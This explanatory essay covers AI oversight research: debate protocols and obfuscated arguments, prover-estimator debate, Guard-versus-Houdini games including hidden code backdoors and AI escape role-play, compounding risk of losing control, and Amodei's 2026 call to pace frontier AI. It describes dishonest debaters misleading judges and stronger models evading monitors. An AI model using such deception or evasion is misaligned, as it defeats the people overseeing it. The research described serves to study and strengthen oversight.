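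Counting prime numbers shows how a long calculation can be reduced to one small check. There are 82,025 primes up to 2^20 (a little over a million). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. Bob asks her for the number in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these two numbers must be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after twenty rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge can settle this with a calculator, without counting the primes herself.

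Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on selection. The judge was a program that tried to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and two AI agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. This fits premise 4, because the agents couldn't alter a pixel and could mislead the judge only by choosing which true pixels to show.

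Human judges have had more mixed results. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Parrish and colleagues found that debate didn't help people answer questions about a story they had little time to read. Michael and colleagues later found that debate did help with the same set of questions. Their judges couldn't read the story at all, but could question the debaters and continue the debate until they felt ready to decide.

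Debate could also help reviewers who have too much to read. Suppose one AI writes a large change to a program and another claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. They trace the disagreement to whether the company's servers run a particular version of a library, and a programmer looks it up. She can pick the winner without reading the rest of the change. But she hasn't followed the idea in the sense the cancellation argument requires. She knows which side won, but she has to trust that the loser was really trying.

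### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater can refute a false argument only if he can find the error in it. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word and decide later what she had meant by it, so they allowed cross-examination. *Debate update* describes a problem they could not fix, which is that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. In BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post, they conclude that this might be an important limitation of debate.

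Suppose Alice wants approval for an unsafe dam. She divides her argument into 1,000 claims about the stress at different points, and each claim takes a month of simulation to check. Bob knows from similar dams that this one will crack, so at least one claim must be false. If only one is false and Bob has time to check ten, he has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Alice may not know which claim is false either. If Bob misses it, the judge finds nothing wrong with the claims he picked, just as she would if the dam were safe.

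This weakens Christiano's reply to Wentworth, because being able to confirm the flaw easily doesn't help people if nobody can tell them where it is.

One response is to make Alice write out everything in enough detail that a human could judge any part of it, but this gives up most of the time that debate was supposed to save. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a mistake in Bob's estimates, Bob wins.

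In the dam example, Bob could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 percent. Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, because she doesn't know where the error is either. If the claims are independent and the dam is safe only when all are true, it has about a 37 percent chance of being safe (0.999 to the 1,000th power), so Alice's argument fails even though Bob never found the flaw.

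Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using about as much computation as she does. An honest Alice can also win if she has an argument made of solvable parts that doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. The dam argument does depend on such differences. If Bob's estimates had been 99.99 percent instead of 99.9, the chance that the dam was safe would have been about 90 percent. So Alice would lose with this argument even if every claim in it were true. She would need a sturdier argument, such as one for a design that holds even if several of the claims are wrong.

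An approval rule should err in this direction, rejecting some good plans to keep out bad ones. But the guarantee is a theorem about idealized debaters, and it assumes that people answer the small questions at the end correctly. The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined the stability condition wrongly, so even specialists in checking arguments can miss a flaw in one of their own.

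### How overseers do against stronger systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the success of oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They used four games between language models. In each game, a Guard tries to catch or stop a Houdini, which is usually the stronger model. The researchers played many pairs of models against each other and gave each model separate ratings for its skill in the two roles. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

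p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. A Guard rated 400 points lower should win about one game in eleven.

Next, they compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily, and level off when there is nothing more to gain. They found this pattern in a simple counting game.

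Finally, they estimated how well nested oversight would work, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the model people are worried about. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of four steps works 80 percent of the time, all four succeed only 41 percent of the time. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

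| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out with other villagers which player is the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is far higher than the figures for the other three games, but it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

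The ratings changed in some encouraging ways. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Among the working backdoors, though, those from stronger models fooled the Guard no more often than those from weaker ones. The theory also suggests that several small steps can work much better than one large one, raising the chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent in the most favorable settings.

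The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a superintelligence. The models are from 2025 or earlier, the researchers told them to be deceptive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. The estimates for nested oversight come from lines fitted to single games, not from chains of models that oversaw one another. All the Guards were also AI systems. People who rely on a chain of models can understand only the weakest model's explanations and have to trust the rest.

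Engels and colleagues also point out that risk builds up when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. A review process that seems very reliable for one proposal may therefore be far too weak for a year of them. If each approval carries a chance p of permanently losing control, the chance of keeping control through n approvals is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, this falls below one half after 69 approvals, which experts who approve 20 proposals a week would reach in less than four weeks. If p is one in 10,000, falling below one half takes more than six years at the same rate.

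### What waiting costs

An approval rule makes people wait for things they want. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. If a machine designed a vaccine that could save 1,000 people a week, every extra week of review would mean 1,000 more deaths. The reviewers would know this and be under constant pressure to hurry, and most of the time hurrying would do no harm.

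This makes it easy for approval to become a habit. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer handles 20 a week. She would meet a dangerous one about once a year. If she approved everything without reading it, she would still be right 99.9 percent of the time, and her record would look excellent until a dangerous proposal got through. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, the typical reviewer ended up approving about twice as many changes without comment.

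*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organization's capacity for oversight from the oversight it carries out, and notes that companies may forgo oversight because of the money or time it takes. A company could therefore employ enough experts and still not use them properly.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) suggests saving human attention for a few important decisions. Computers would run every mechanical check, and accountable people would make the final call only when a change affects a recorded decision or an agreement about how parts of the system work together. This should make careless approval less likely, since each person would see fewer cases. But somebody still has to recognize the important cases, and Hardy's forecast about number theory shows how badly an expert can misjudge importance.

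The biggest problem with the rule may be rivals who don't follow it. Suppose two companies each need four months to build a new generation of AI, and one adds two months of review to each generation. After two years, the careful company has built four generations and its rival has built six. If the rival builds the first superintelligence, the careful company's rule won't protect anyone.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, addressed this problem in his September 2026 essay. He wants companies to slow down enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he doesn't propose that people approve each of a machine's actions. He wants the slowdown because AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly behaved group of agents can do. He worries that within 6 to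 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with regulators. Anthropic has committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The first step could also help with premise 4, because evaluators who can examine how a company trains its models don't have to rely on what the company chooses to tell them.

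Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. No company could safely take that much time alone. Epoch AI estimated the lead over open models at four months, so a one-year pause would last three times as long as the lead.

Other industry leaders responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the full plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. His question applies to any rule that requires approval, because a company that profits from a proposal is a poor choice to approve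 it.

Governments were less willing. As Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. Amodei had also asked for tighter American controls on chip exports and admitted that the hardest dilemma was what to do if China didn't slow down. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concluded from these reactions that the slowdown probably won't happen.

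How much a country loses by waiting depends on what a lead in AI is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. If he is right, a country that spends a few more months on review loses some income and prestige, and it can probably accept that loss even if its rivals don't wait. If a few months can decide who gains control, as Kokotajlo feared, a long review would be too dangerous for any country unless its rivals had agreed to wait as well.
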